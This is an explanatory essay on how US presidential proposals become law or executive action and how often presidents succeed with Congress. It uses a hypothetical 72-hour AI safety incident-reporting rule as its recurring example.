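# Presidential advocacy, enacted law and executive action, with mandatory AI safety rules as the case

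## What must happen before a president's proposal binds anyone?

In the United States, presidents and governors can propose laws but cannot pass them. The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate. A president's proposal becomes a statute when both chambers approve the same text and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides the president's veto. Presidents also act without Congress by giving orders to federal agencies, which issue regulations, enforce existing statutes, buy goods and license exports. Governors work under similar arrangements in their states.

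Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) involve both routes. At the end of September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Five weeks later, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so from January 2027 Trump, a Republican, will need Democratic votes for any AI statute he wants.

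Suppose a president says in a speech that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, must report any serious safety incident to a federal agency within 72 hours. The speech alone would not legally require them to do so.

### From the speech to a statute

The White House first needs a member of Congress to sponsor the proposal. Only members may introduce bills, though they occasionally introduce one at the president's request, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. Someone must also turn the proposal into legal text that specifies which companies must report which incidents to which agency, and what happens to a company that doesn't. Lawyers in each chamber's Legislative Counsel office usually help with the wording.

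The bill then goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker sends it to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, while in the Senate it normally goes to one. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair decides which ones to consider. The committee may hold a hearing, but the decisive step is the markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote by simple majority on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote.

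Even then, the House does not have to take up the bill. Majority-party leaders choose which bills reach the floor, and they mainly use two procedures. Under "suspension of the rules," the House debates a bill for at most 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments, and passes it only if two-thirds of those voting agree. Most bills that get a House vote are considered under this procedure, which suits measures with support in both parties. For a contested bill, the leaders ask the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of thirteen seats, to write terms for debate and amendment. The House adopts those terms, considers amendments, and then passes the bill by a simple majority, which is 218 if all 435 members vote.

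The Senate has no equivalent way for a bare majority to force a decision. Senators can debate most questions without limit, and using that right to block a vote is called a filibuster. To end debate, sixteen senators must sign a cloture motion, and three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 members, must vote for it, normally two days of session later. The Senate may then spend up to 30 more hours on the bill before a final vote, which requires only a simple majority. As the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes, most bills can face this obstacle twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself. Senators often avoid this procedure by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block.

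A bill that Trump championed in 2026 stalled in the Senate. In his State of the Union address on 24 February, he asked Congress to approve the SAVE America Act, which would require voters to show identification and to prove citizenship when they register. His party controlled both chambers, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, supported the bill. But Democrats held 47 seats and opposed it. *Senate Republicans say votes aren't there to change filibuster rules* (Rimmer, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reported that one Republican, Lisa Murkowski, also opposed it. That left supporters about eight votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

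Some Republicans wanted to remove the threshold. The Senate has already lowered it to a simple majority for nominations, and a party-line vote could do the same for bills. Thune said he did not have the votes for that. Senator Mike Lee proposed instead to make opponents hold the floor and speak, but conceded that he was "a few votes shy". Through March, Trump urged Thune to name the Republican holdouts and predicted that they would never win election again. By mid-April the House had passed the bill but the Senate had not voted on it, according to KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026). Political scientists call legislators whose votes decide an outcome pivotal, and here they were senators who did not already agree with Trump.

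If both chambers pass a bill, they must still agree on every word. Usually the second chamber accepts the text it receives. Otherwise the chambers exchange amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a single version. Neither chamber may amend that version, and it may need another cloture vote in the Senate. If the House gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and the Senate gave them 15 days, the bill could not become law until both chambers agreed on the same deadline.

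The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, the bill becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents its return. In that case the bill dies by pocket veto, which Congress cannot override. An ordinary veto stands unless two-thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to override it. The U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* counted 2,597 vetoes between 1789 and 2025. Congress has overridden 112 of them, about 4 percent of all vetoes, or 7 percent of ordinary ones.

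Near-universal support for a bill does not guarantee a veto override. In December 2025 Trump vetoed two bills that had passed both chambers without a dissenting vote, as Wake Up To Politics' *Trump vs. Every Member of Congress* recounts. One would have eased work on a water pipeline in rural Colorado, and the other would have let a Native American tribe protect a village in the Everglades from flooding, according to E&E News' *Will Congress override Trump's vetoes?*. Congress did not override either veto. Members who vote for a bill when doing so carries no political risk may not vote to override a president of their own party.

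A president who asked for a law will normally sign it. For such a president, the veto is mainly useful for shaping what the law contains, because threatening to reject a bill can win changes before it passes. Political scientists call this veto bargaining. The executive branch publishes its positions on pending bills, and the White House's *Statements of Administration Policy* lists several for April 2026.

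The thresholds have different effects in the Congress that meets in January 2027. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) and The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) give the Democratic seat counts used to work out the last column.

| Step | Votes needed if all members vote | Democratic seats, January 2027 | Republican votes needed if Democrats are united |
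|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 of 435 | at least 259 | none |
| House passage under suspension | 290 of 435 | at least 259 | up to 31 |
| Senate cloture | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 of 100 | 56 | none |
| House override of a veto | 290 of 435 | at least 259 | up to 31 |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could pass an AI bill through the House on their own, but they could not get it through the Senate, let alone override a veto by a hostile president. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, The Rio Times reported, though on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. His own proposals face difficulty earlier in the process, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor.

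### Ways around some of the steps

A sponsor who cannot get floor time or votes for a separate bill may attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to enact every year or by a deadline. The usual example is the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed annually for more than sixty years. The attached measure does not need its own place on the calendar, and a member who dislikes it has to weigh that objection against everything else in the package. The package is still subject to cloture in the Senate and must still go to the president to be signed or vetoed. Leaders who negotiate the final text can also remove the measure.

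Must-pass bills also give opponents leverage. After federal agents killed two American citizens in Minnesota in the winter of 2026, Senate Democrats refused to advance money for immigration enforcement until agencies accepted reforms such as body cameras and a ban on face masks. The Department of Homeland Security shut down on 14 February. In late March the Senate agreed unanimously to fund everything in the department except the disputed agencies, but the House passed a bill funding all of it. Because the two chambers had passed different texts, neither became law. The shutdown was still going in mid-April, KIOS reported, and Republicans had turned to budget reconciliation to get around the Democrats.

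Reconciliation is a procedure for bills that change spending, revenue or the federal debt limit. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs named committees to meet fiscal targets. The committees' proposals go into a single bill. Senate debate on it is limited to 20 hours, so it can pass by a simple majority without a cloture vote. Congress has considered 29 such bills since 1980 and enacted 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). Presidents vetoed four, and one failed in the Senate. The enacted bills took an average of 148 days to go from budget resolution to law. This record is a poor guide to a safety bill's prospects because party leaders tend to start the process when they expect to hold a majority, and the procedure is limited to fiscal matters.

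The Byrd rule limits reconciliation bills to budgetary matters. It sets six tests for "extraneous" material, and any senator may object to a provision that fails one of them. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the threshold reconciliation was meant to avoid. The invented reporting duty would very probably fail, since it changes neither federal spending nor revenue. Adding a fine would bring in some money, but another test excludes provisions whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to their other purposes. Funding for an agency to hire inspectors to check compliance with the duty would stand a better chance than the duty itself.

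### What a president can do without a new statute

A president's most familiar tool is the executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. It binds those agencies, but it binds private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power. A president could order an agency to design a form for reporting AI incidents, but the order alone would not require developers to fill it in. The next president can revoke an executive order by signing another, although work that agencies have already finished may survive.

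An agency can bind companies directly by issuing a rule, a regulation that is authorized by a statute and has the force of law. The agency usually has to publish a draft, take public comments and explain its final choice, which often takes more than a year. A new administration can quickly withdraw an unfinished rule, but to repeal a finished one it generally has to follow the same procedure and defend its reasons in court.

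Congress can also cancel a recent rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets the Senate act by simple majority within a limited period. The Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Senate schedule* lists one such vote planned for November 2025, on a federal land-management plan for the Buffalo field office area. The president can veto these resolutions, so the rules most at risk are those issued under a previous president.

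Agencies also choose which violations to pursue, which is known as enforcement discretion. This creates no new duty, but it affects what happens to a company that ignores an existing one. A new administration can reverse the enforcement policy at once. Because the law itself never changed, it may also be able to pursue violations from the earlier period if the time limit for bringing a case has not run out.

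The government is also a large customer. It can require the 72-hour report in its contracts and refuse to buy from developers that will not accept the term. That binds developers that want the government's business, and breaking the term is a breach of contract. A developer with enough private customers can decline to sell to the government. A later president can drop the requirement from new contracts, but existing ones keep it until they expire or the parties change them.

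Export controls are more coercive. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can require a license before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. The controls bind exporters and, in many cases, foreign companies that pass American items on. They restrict where chips and software may go but don't govern how a developer tests a model in the United States. A later president can loosen or tighten them fairly quickly, because the statute exempts most of these decisions from ordinary rulemaking procedure.

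Finally, a president can ask companies to agree to safety measures voluntarily, as in the September 2026 accord. Administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for it. The companies promised that by 31 December they would each have an in-house team and an outside auditor checking the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. A later president can stop asking for these measures without repealing anything, and a company can stop complying.

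### One duty in three legal forms

A mandatory AI safety regime has three parts: a legal duty on developers, an authority that can check whether they comply, and a penalty or stop order for those that do not. If no official can demand a developer's records, a duty to report incidents depends largely on the developer's honesty. If officials can see the records but cannot impose a penalty or stop order, a developer can treat a finding against it as only bad publicity.

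Suppose the sentence from the speech, "developers must report any serious safety incident within 72 hours", becomes part of a statute that also lets an agency inspect records and fine offenders. It then binds every company the statute covers, whoever is president, until Congress repeals it through the same long process or a court strikes it down. A president who dislikes the law can still cut back enforcement, so companies may still be legally required to report incidents even though the agency has stopped checking whether they do.

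An agency rule requiring AI companies to file reports can bind them as firmly as a statute, but only if an existing statute lets the agency demand those reports and punish companies that refuse. Otherwise, a court can set the rule aside. How far existing statutes extend is a separate legal question.

A pledge to report creates no legal duty to do so. A developer that reports late has broken its promise but generally has not violated the law, although a public promise that misleads customers may violate consumer-protection law. The White House accord has dates and auditors, as a regulatory regime would, but the companies hire the auditors and the accord is voluntary.

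Whether a president's advocacy produces law is a separate question from whether executive action changes outcomes. Counting the presidential requests that Congress grants gives a success rate, but a president may have endorsed bills that were going to pass anyway. Influence is the difference the president's effort made, and estimating it requires some idea of what Congress would have done otherwise. The legal form of an executive action does not by itself determine its effect. An agency may ignore a binding order or carry it out badly. A company may hire an auditor because of a pledge that no court would enforce, or it may announce under the pledge what it had already planned to do. Telling these cases apart requires comparing what agencies and companies did before and after the action.

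## How often do presidents get the laws they ask for?

Since 1965, Congress has fully enacted about 24 percent of the requests that presidents made in their annual addresses. Yet some presidents have won nine out of ten of the congressional votes on which they took a side. The second figure can be higher because it leaves out requests that never came to a vote.

### What researchers count

CQ Roll Call, a news organization that covers Congress, has kept the best-known score of presidents' success in congressional votes since the early 1950s. Each year its staff identify the votes on which the president had stated a clear position beforehand and calculate how often that position won. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Year* lists scores of 93 percent for Lyndon Johnson in 1965, about 82 percent for Ronald Reagan in 1981, 63 percent for George H. W. Bush in 1989 and about 86 percent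 for Bill Clinton in 1993.

A bill that dies in committee does not lower this score, and nominations can raise it. Roll Call's *Vote Studies 2025* (2026) explains that final Senate votes on nominees count as tests of the president's position. Nominees need only a simple majority and no House vote, so a president whose party holds the Senate can win many of these votes. Critics also object that the score ignores differences in bills' importance. Franklin and Fix (2016), in *The Best of Times and the Worst of Times*, acknowledge this but consider the score valid for studying long periods.

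The political scientists Donna Hoffman and Alison Howard instead track what presidents request in the State of the Union address and similar speeches to Congress. Dominican University of California's *ABC News Cites Professor Howard's State of Union Studies* reports that, of 1,871 requests since 1965, Congress fully enacted 23.9 percent and partly enacted 13.3 percent, while 62.7 percent failed. A request counts as fully enacted only if Congress enacts the whole policy within a year of the speech, according to a FiveThirtyEight article quoted in The Daily Parker's *More follow-up from Tuesday* (2018).

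David Mayhew, another political scientist, found that Congress enacted a much higher share of proposals, about 60 percent. His dataset, *Major White House legislative proposals during first two years of presidential terms* (Mayhew, 2011), covers 1949 to 2006. It leaves out minor requests and the second half of each term, when presidents tend to do worse.

Congressional leaders fail to pass their own agendas about as often as presidents do. James Curry and Frances Lee used leaders' opening speeches, the bill numbers reserved for leaders, and press coverage to identify 254 priorities of House and Senate majority parties between 1985 and 2016. The majority got most of what it wanted on 20 percent of them, some on 31 percent, and nothing on 49 percent. Only ten priorities (4 percent) became laws that gave the majority most of what it wanted even though most of the other party voted no in both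 chambers and none of that party's top leaders endorsed the law. Nine of those ten laws passed when the president's party controlled both chambers.

These studies measure how much of an agenda passes, but Edwards, Barrett and Peake (1997), in *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government*, looked for important bills that failed. They began with more than 2,000 failed bills from 1947 to 1992 and kept those that had received a hearing or had died because of a policy disagreement. They judged that 638 of these would have mattered if enacted, and the president had taken a position on 519 of the 638.

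The number of important bills that failed was much higher under divided government than under unified government. Presidents also opposed a larger number of important bills when the other party ran Congress, but they did not support fewer. Mayhew had earlier found that about the same number of important laws passed under either arrangement. Both findings can be true, because an opposition Congress also advances bills that the president will try to block. The extra failures are therefore a poor measure of how a president's own requests will fare.

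### How the same ten requests produce three rates

Suppose a president asks Congress for ten laws. Within a year, Congress enacts two as requested and two in a weaker form that the president accepts. A fifth bill passes the House but fails to get 60 votes in the Senate. The other five never reach the floor of either chamber.

The success rate is 20 percent if only full enactment counts, and 40 percent if partial enactment also counts. A score based on votes would be 90 percent, assuming each chamber voted once on each bill. The president would have won all eight votes on the four laws and the House vote on the fifth bill, but lost the Senate vote on that bill.

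The president could also improve these numbers by making fewer requests. Without the five requests that never reached the floor, the full-enactment rate would double to 40 percent, though Congress would have passed the same laws. Presidents vary widely in how many requests they make. Clinton made 87 in 2000 and Barack Obama made five in 2016, although both were in their last year and faced a Congress run by the other party.

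A similar effect can influence vote scores, because a president can drop a position before losing. In 2025 Trump opposed a measure directing the Justice Department to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. House members then used a discharge petition, which lets a majority bring a bill to the floor over its leaders' objections. When the petition was clearly going to succeed, Trump told House Republicans to support the measure, while still calling the issue a "hoax". Roll Call decided that he had no clear position by the time of the vote, so it did not count the vote as a defeat.

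None of these rates measures how much of a proposal survives in the final text. Andrew Barrett and Matthew Eshbaugh-Soha (2007) compared the substance of enacted laws with what presidents had wanted, and found that presidents got more of what they wanted under unified government. If a president proposed AI safety rules and Congress kept incident reporting by developers but dropped inspections and fines, the law would probably count as a partial success, but it would not create a mandatory safety regime. The full-enactment rate is therefore the better guide for such rules.

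### When presidents do better

Which party controls Congress is the strongest predictor of whether presidents get the laws they ask for. Jon Bond and Richard Fleisher's *The President in the Legislative Arena* (1990) argues that a president's success depends mainly on the party and ideological makeup of Congress, and much less on personal skill.

Using CQ scores for 1954 to 2011, Franklin and Fix found that a president's score was about 32 points lower in the House when the other party controlled it, and about 19 points lower in the Senate, after allowing for approval and party-line voting. The gap grew with polarization. Each ten-point rise in their measure of party unity widened it by about 5.5 points in the House and 4.9 points in the Senate. When the president's party was in control, party unity had no clear effect on the score.

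This does not fit easily with the earlier finding that divided government mainly increases failures among bills the president opposes. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the study of failed bills covered only the years through 1992, before much of the recent polarization. That study also counted important bills, while the other used annual scores.

Franklin and Fix suggest that a president with a united majority in Congress can act somewhat like a prime minister. But a prime minister can lose office by losing a vote of confidence, which gives the governing party a strong reason to stay together, while a president who loses a major bill stays until the end of the term. Sebastián Saiegh compared governments' legislative records across many countries and finds that prime ministers generally get a larger share of their bills passed than presidents do. Those rates also depend on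 what governments choose to propose, because a prime minister can hold back a bill that looks likely to lose.

The evidence on approval ratings is less consistent. In 1985 Douglas Rivers and Nancy Rose estimated that each point of public approval brought roughly one more point of legislative success. Franklin and Fix found an effect of about 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Brandice Canes-Wrone and Scott de Marchi (2002) looked only at legislation that was both complex and prominent with the public, and found that a ten-point gain in approval raised the president's probability of success by 16 percent. That estimate is more relevant to an AI safety bill, which would be complex, but it applies only if voters are paying attention to the issue.

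Presidents also tend to do better early on. *History against Obama's State of the Union proposals* (2015) reports that every president since Johnson except Clinton had a lower success rate after his first year. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's State of the Union Address* (2016) also found higher rates after an election or re-election. In the CQ data, a president's first year added about seven points in the House and five in the Senate, though both estimates fell just short of statistical significance. But timing helps little when Congress is hostile. In 2013, just after his re-election, Obama made 41 requests and Congress enacted 4.9 percent of them, even counting those enacted only in part. That was then the lowest rate for any year since 1965.

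How a proposal was prepared may also matter. Villalobos, Vaughn and Azari examined presidential proposals from 1949 to 2010 and found that they succeeded more often when the president's message highlighted the role of agency experts in drafting the legislation, possibly because the bills themselves were better. Claiming an electoral mandate or appealing to bipartisanship had no apparent effect on success.

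Recent addresses show how far a single year can depart from these patterns. The figures come from Dominican University of California, except the partly enacted share, which is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Address | Control of Congress | Requests | Fully enacted | Partly enacted | Not enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2017 | President's party | 23 | 4.3% | 17.4% | 78.3% |
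| Trump, 2018 | President's party | 24 | 25.0% | 4.2% | 70.8% |
| Trump, 2019 | Divided | 20 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Trump, 2020 | Divided | 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Biden, 2021 | President's party | 43 | 7.0% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| Biden, 2023 | Divided | 47 | 14.9% | 2.1% | 83.0% |
| Biden, 2024 | Divided | 37 | 18.9% | 5.4% | 75.7% |

In these seven years, presidents got 10 of 90 requests in full under unified government and 18 of 116 under divided government. Over the longer period from Johnson to Obama, presidents did better under unified government, with an average success rate of 32.7 percent when their party held both chambers, compared with about 25 percent overall. Seven addresses are too few to overturn that finding, and the one-year limit can exclude later successes. In April 2021, for instance, Joe Biden asked Congress to let Medicare, the public health insurance program for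 older Americans, negotiate drug prices. Congress did so in August 2022, after the limit had passed.

### Trump in 2017 and 2025

The same president can get sharply different results even under unified government. *Political Leverage and Legislative Strategy* (Lee 2026) compares the first years of Trump's two terms. Republicans held 241 House seats and 52 Senate seats in 2017, compared with 220 and 53 in 2025. Trump's average approval over the first six months was only 3.3 points higher in his second term.

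By August 2017, Congress had passed almost none of Trump's agenda and failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. It passed a major tax cut that December. In 2025, by contrast, Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July. The law made the earlier tax cuts permanent, added work requirements to Medicaid and food assistance, and greatly expanded funding for immigration enforcement. Before the August recess, Congress also passed an immigration detention law, rules for cryptocurrency and a package of spending cuts he had requested.

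Lee attributes much of the difference to Trump's stronger position within his party. The number of House Republicans representing districts he had lost fell from 23 in 2017 to three in 2025. House Speaker Mike Johnson owed his post partly to Trump's endorsement, whereas the party's leaders in 2017 had held theirs before Trump became president. Between those years, Republicans who crossed Trump were more likely to face primary challengers and lose renomination, so his threats carried more weight.

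Johnson's strategy also mattered. He put most of the agenda into one bill, set early deadlines and made reluctant Republicans vote on it. Members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, condemned the Senate's version but gave in without winning changes to the text. Republicans had another reason to pass something because the tax cuts were due to expire.

Republicans also held one more Senate seat in 2025 than in 2017. Three Republican senators voted against the health care repeal in 2017, leaving 49 in favor. Three voted against the 2025 bill, but the extra seat left 50 in favor, so the vice president could break the tie. With only two years to compare, it is hard to tell how much of the outcome came from Trump's influence and how much from the extra seat or the tax deadline.

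The method also has limited use for AI safety rules, because the 2025 bill went through reconciliation and a safety duty would probably fail the Byrd rule. The SAVE America Act could not use reconciliation either, and it stalled under the same Senate majority.

### From a success rate to a forecast

A high success rate is not evidence of influence. If a president endorses ten bills that would have passed anyway, all ten become law, but the endorsements changed nothing. Another president might back ten bills that each have a 5 percent chance of passing and, by bargaining hard, raise each chance to 20 percent. On average, two of those bills will pass instead of 0.5, so this president adds 1.5 laws with a success rate of only 20 percent.

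Researchers rarely know how likely a bill would have been to pass without the president's efforts. They can test the president's influence indirectly by checking whether supposedly skilled presidents do better than their circumstances predict. Franklin and Fix tried this for Johnson and Reagan and found no clear advantage for either. That is some evidence against large personal effects, but an annual score of a president's success could miss work on a single bill, particularly work to get it to a vote.

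If Trump asks the new Congress in early 2027 for a mandatory AI safety regime, the long-run rate of 24 percent for full enactment within a year is a reasonable starting estimate. The chance is probably lower, because Congress fully enacted only 28 of the 206 requests in the seven recent addresses above, or about 14 percent, and Democrats will control both chambers.

Other factors raise the estimate. Congress has two years to act, and a request that the White House treats as a priority should do better than one of forty lines in a speech. The party split might also matter less than usual if Democratic leaders wanted such a law. Of the majority-party priorities in Curry and Lee's study that became law in some form, 86 percent had the support of at least one top minority-party leader.

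Historical averages become much less useful once there is a bill, because they can't show whether a committee chair will schedule a markup, whether sponsors have 60 votes in the Senate, or whether the penalties will survive negotiation. It would be reasonable to raise the estimate of the bill's chances well above the historical rate after a committee vote with support from both parties, and to put it close to zero if the chair refuses to hold a hearing.

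## Does a president's public campaign change minds or votes?

Presidents seldom persuade many voters to support a policy they would otherwise oppose. A public campaign can still get a bill onto the agenda or rally the president's party behind it, but it can also lead the other party to oppose it. That opposition matters most when a bill needs votes from both parties.

### How persuasion is supposed to work

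Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, set out the classic theory in *Presidential Power* (1960). He argued that presidents have to bargain with legislators because they cannot order them to vote for a bill. Persuasion, he wrote, "deals in the coin of self-interest" (quoted in Beckmann, *Pushing the Agenda*). A senator who thinks a policy is mediocre might still vote for it because the president backs a local project, accepts an amendment or shares the credit.

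Truman sought Republican cooperation on the Marshall Plan, the program of aid to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, and presented it as a bipartisan project. Republicans controlled Congress, and he was politically weak. Neustadt thought Truman would have lost otherwise, according to *Politics or Policy?* (Villalobos, Vaughn and Azari, 2012).

In 1986 Samuel Kernell described a different strategy, which he called going public. The president appeals directly to voters and hopes they will pressure Congress. For this to change a legislator's vote, people have to hear the appeal, agree with it, and care enough that their representative worries about losing the next election. Kernell documented how regularly presidents tried this, but Villalobos and colleagues note that there has been little evidence that it works.

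Brandice Canes-Wrone, who wrote *Who Leads Whom?* (2006), thinks going public can work when voters already agree with the president. CJR's *The People Have Spoken* (2009) reports her comparison of two of Ronald Reagan's goals. Early in his first term, he used existing public support for his tax cuts to win in Congress. He also wanted to abolish the departments of Energy and Education, but the public didn't favor this, and he could neither change its mind nor get the law passed. The tax appeal didn't need to change voters' minds because it drew attention to a position they already held, which made opposing them riskier for legislators.

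Canes-Wrone allows exceptions. Voters know less about foreign policy and hold fewer fixed opinions on it, so presidents can sway them more easily. People may also defer to a popular president when an issue is technical or the public debate is new.

Matthew Beckmann studied major domestic legislation from 1953 to 2004 and argues that presidents do most of their coalition building before any vote. They push an issue onto the congressional calendar, help the leading supporters of their version, and discourage leading opponents from offering an alternative. Legislators may then have to choose between the president's version and current law.

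A president can change the law by influencing which proposals reach the floor, without changing the deciding senator's mind. Suppose the senator with the deciding vote on the invented 72-hour reporting rule prefers a 15-day deadline but would accept 72 hours over no rule. The senator will vote for 15 days if both versions reach the floor, but for 72 hours if the president has persuaded the committee chair to advance only that version and no one offers the 15-day deadline as an amendment.

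Beckmann thinks standard tests have underestimated presidents because they look only at the final vote and miss that influence. He also argues that changing minds at the end is hard because pivotal legislators are usually far from the president ideologically. On a scale where the greatest possible distance is 2, George W. Bush stood 0.76 from the middle member of the House in 2003–04 and 1.27 from the senator whose vote would break a filibuster. Of the ten presidents in the study, only Jimmy Carter took office with pivotal legislators in both chambers who broadly shared his outlook, and then only barely.

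### What the polls show

George Edwards, who co-wrote the study of important failed bills, is the best-known skeptic of going public. His book *On Deaf Ears* (2003) examined polls on the policies that presidents had promoted, including those of Reagan and Bill Clinton, both known as excellent communicators. According to his summary in *The Potential for Presidential Leadership* (Edwards 2020), the public opposed most of their initiatives, and after they campaigned for a policy, opinion typically moved away from them. Edwards claims that presidential speech rarely changes opinion, although a 2004 review of *On Deaf Ears* describes him as arguing that it never does.

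Reagan's campaign to fund the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, is one of Edwards's examples. Reagan repeatedly spoke on television and to Congress, hoping for the kind of public pressure he believed had helped pass his economic program. He wrote in his memoirs that many Americans didn't know where Nicaragua was, and that too few of those who cared would press Congress about it. Barack Obama had a similar experience with policies that were unpopular when he announced them. The Affordable Care Act still lacked majority support six years after it passed.

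Polls taken before and after a speech cannot isolate its effect. Opponents also campaign, events intervene, and a president may speak most about policies already in trouble. Without the speeches, support might have fallen further. There is also evidence that the public tends to move against whichever party governs, because Democrats make more liberal policy, and Republicans more conservative policy, than a moderate public wants. Some of the movement after a speech may therefore be a reaction to the government's policies. But Edwards finds the same disappointing pattern for many presidents and issues, which makes a large and regular persuasive effect unlikely.

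Edwards argues that the presidents who got a lot of legislation passed did so by recognizing favorable conditions and using them quickly. When Franklin Roosevelt called Congress into special session in 1933, he planned to ask for only a banking bill, legal beer and budget cuts. The House passed the banking bill after 38 minutes of debate, with only one copy of the text in the chamber. Seeing how willing Congress was to act, Roosevelt kept it in session and sent it much of what became the New Deal.

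Lyndon Johnson also had liberal majorities in both chambers of Congress in 1965 and 1966, and they had wanted many of his policies for years. Democrats lost 47 House seats and four Senate seats in the 1966 elections. Legislating then became much harder, though Johnson was presumably just as persuasive in 1967 as in 1965.

These cases are good evidence that conditions matter more than eloquence, but not that the president's work was unimportant. Johnson's aides remembered relentless pressure on Congress to act while the majority lasted, and a less determined president might have passed fewer bills. Edwards accepts that presidents can win over a few undecided legislators, which may be enough in a close vote. His view is also compatible with much of Beckmann's, since a president who gets a bill scheduled while Congress is receptive is exploiting an opportunity. They disagree more about how much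 a president can do to create one.

### Bush's Social Security campaign

In 2005 Bush tried to create the public support he needed to let younger workers put part of their Social Security taxes, which fund the federal retirement program, into private investment accounts. He had raised the idea in his 2004 re-election campaign and treated his victory as a mandate. The White House began a large effort to mobilize public opinion in mid-January, and two weeks later Bush made Social Security the center of his State of the Union address, according to Brookings' *Why the 2005 Social Security Initiative Failed* (2007).

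The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported in February that Republicans in Congress wanted Bush to take a visible lead and offer more detail. In early March the administration announced a tour of 60 cities in 60 days. Bush would travel at least one day a week until 1 May, and the Treasury secretary at least two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Team Is Going on the Offensive*. Some stops were meant to help particular legislators. Bush appeared with Mike Ferguson of New Jersey, a Republican congressman who had taken no position on the accounts. Ferguson introduced Bush by saying he had started an important "national conversation", the Sun Journal reported. Democratic senators held their own forums in four cities to oppose the plan.

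Pew Research Center's *Bush Failing in Social Security Push* (2005) gives the early polling. Roll Call's *Social Security* (2005) and Brookings give the Gallup results.

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2004 | Favor private accounts (Pew) | 58% |
| December 2004 | Favor private accounts (Pew) | 54% |
| Around the State of the Union, February 2005 | Disapprove of Bush's handling of Social Security (Gallup) | 48% |
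| 16–21 February 2005 | Favor private accounts (Pew) | 46% |
| 29 April–1 May 2005 | Disapprove of Bush's handling of Social Security (Gallup) | 58% |
| June 2005 | Disapprove of Bush's handling of Social Security (Gallup) | 64% |

The 12-point fall in support for private accounts in the Pew polls came before the tour started, so the tour cannot explain it, though the earlier speeches might explain part of it. A New York Times/CBS News poll in late February showed a smaller decline, with 43 percent saying the accounts were a good idea, two points lower than in January. Disapproval of Bush's handling of the issue kept rising during and after the tour, but people could disapprove of his handling and still like the accounts.

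Bush drew attention to his Social Security proposal. The share of people who had heard a lot about it rose from 23 to 43 percent between December and February, and two-thirds of the public agreed with him that the program would run short of money. But Pew Research Center found that support for the proposal declined as people became more aware of it. Earlier polls had asked about an appealing idea in the abstract, but once there was a real plan, people also heard about investment risk and possible benefit cuts.

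Support held up among Republicans, 68 percent of whom favored the accounts in February, but it fell 17 points in two months among conservative and moderate Democrats. These were the Democrats Bush had the best chance of persuading. He needed votes from some Democratic senators because Republicans held 55 Senate seats, five short of the number needed to end a filibuster. Opponents of the accounts were also more certain of their views than supporters were, with 68 percent of opponents saying they would not change their minds, compared with 53 percent of supporters.

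By early summer, congressional Democrats were united against the plan and Republicans were divided. Hurricane Katrina struck in late August and further damaged Bush's standing, after which congressional leaders dropped the effort. In October, Bush acknowledged that it had failed. Neither chamber held a floor vote on a bill to create the accounts, so the failure of his main domestic priority did not lower his success score.

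It is hard to know whether quiet negotiation would have worked better. Many Democrats disliked private accounts on principle and could keep the existing program by doing nothing. The campaign was probably a mistake, but even a good strategy might not have won over five Democratic senators.

### Do presidents choose divisive issues or make them divisive?

Democrats had reasons to oppose Bush besides the policy itself. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), Frances Lee argues that legislators in both parties have a political stake in whether the president succeeds. Voters see the president as the leader of a party, so a victory tends to help that party's members of Congress. Members of the other party gain little from it and may suffer at the next election, so they have an incentive to oppose a president's initiative even when they don't strongly object to its contents.

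Lee tested this with Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Simply comparing bills on the president's agenda with all other bills could be misleading, because presidents may prefer to campaign on subjects where the parties already disagree, such as taxes or welfare, and leave less divisive ones to others. The parties would then be farther apart on the president's bills even if the president's involvement had no effect.

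To deal with this, Lee classified votes by subject and compared votes on items that presidents championed with other votes, controlling for subject and other influences on partisanship. She also analyzed votes on ideologically divisive issues separately. The parties were still systematically farther apart on the items that presidents championed. On less ideological issues, 39 percent of Senate votes divided along party lines when the president had taken no position, compared with 56 percent when the president had taken one, according to Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010).

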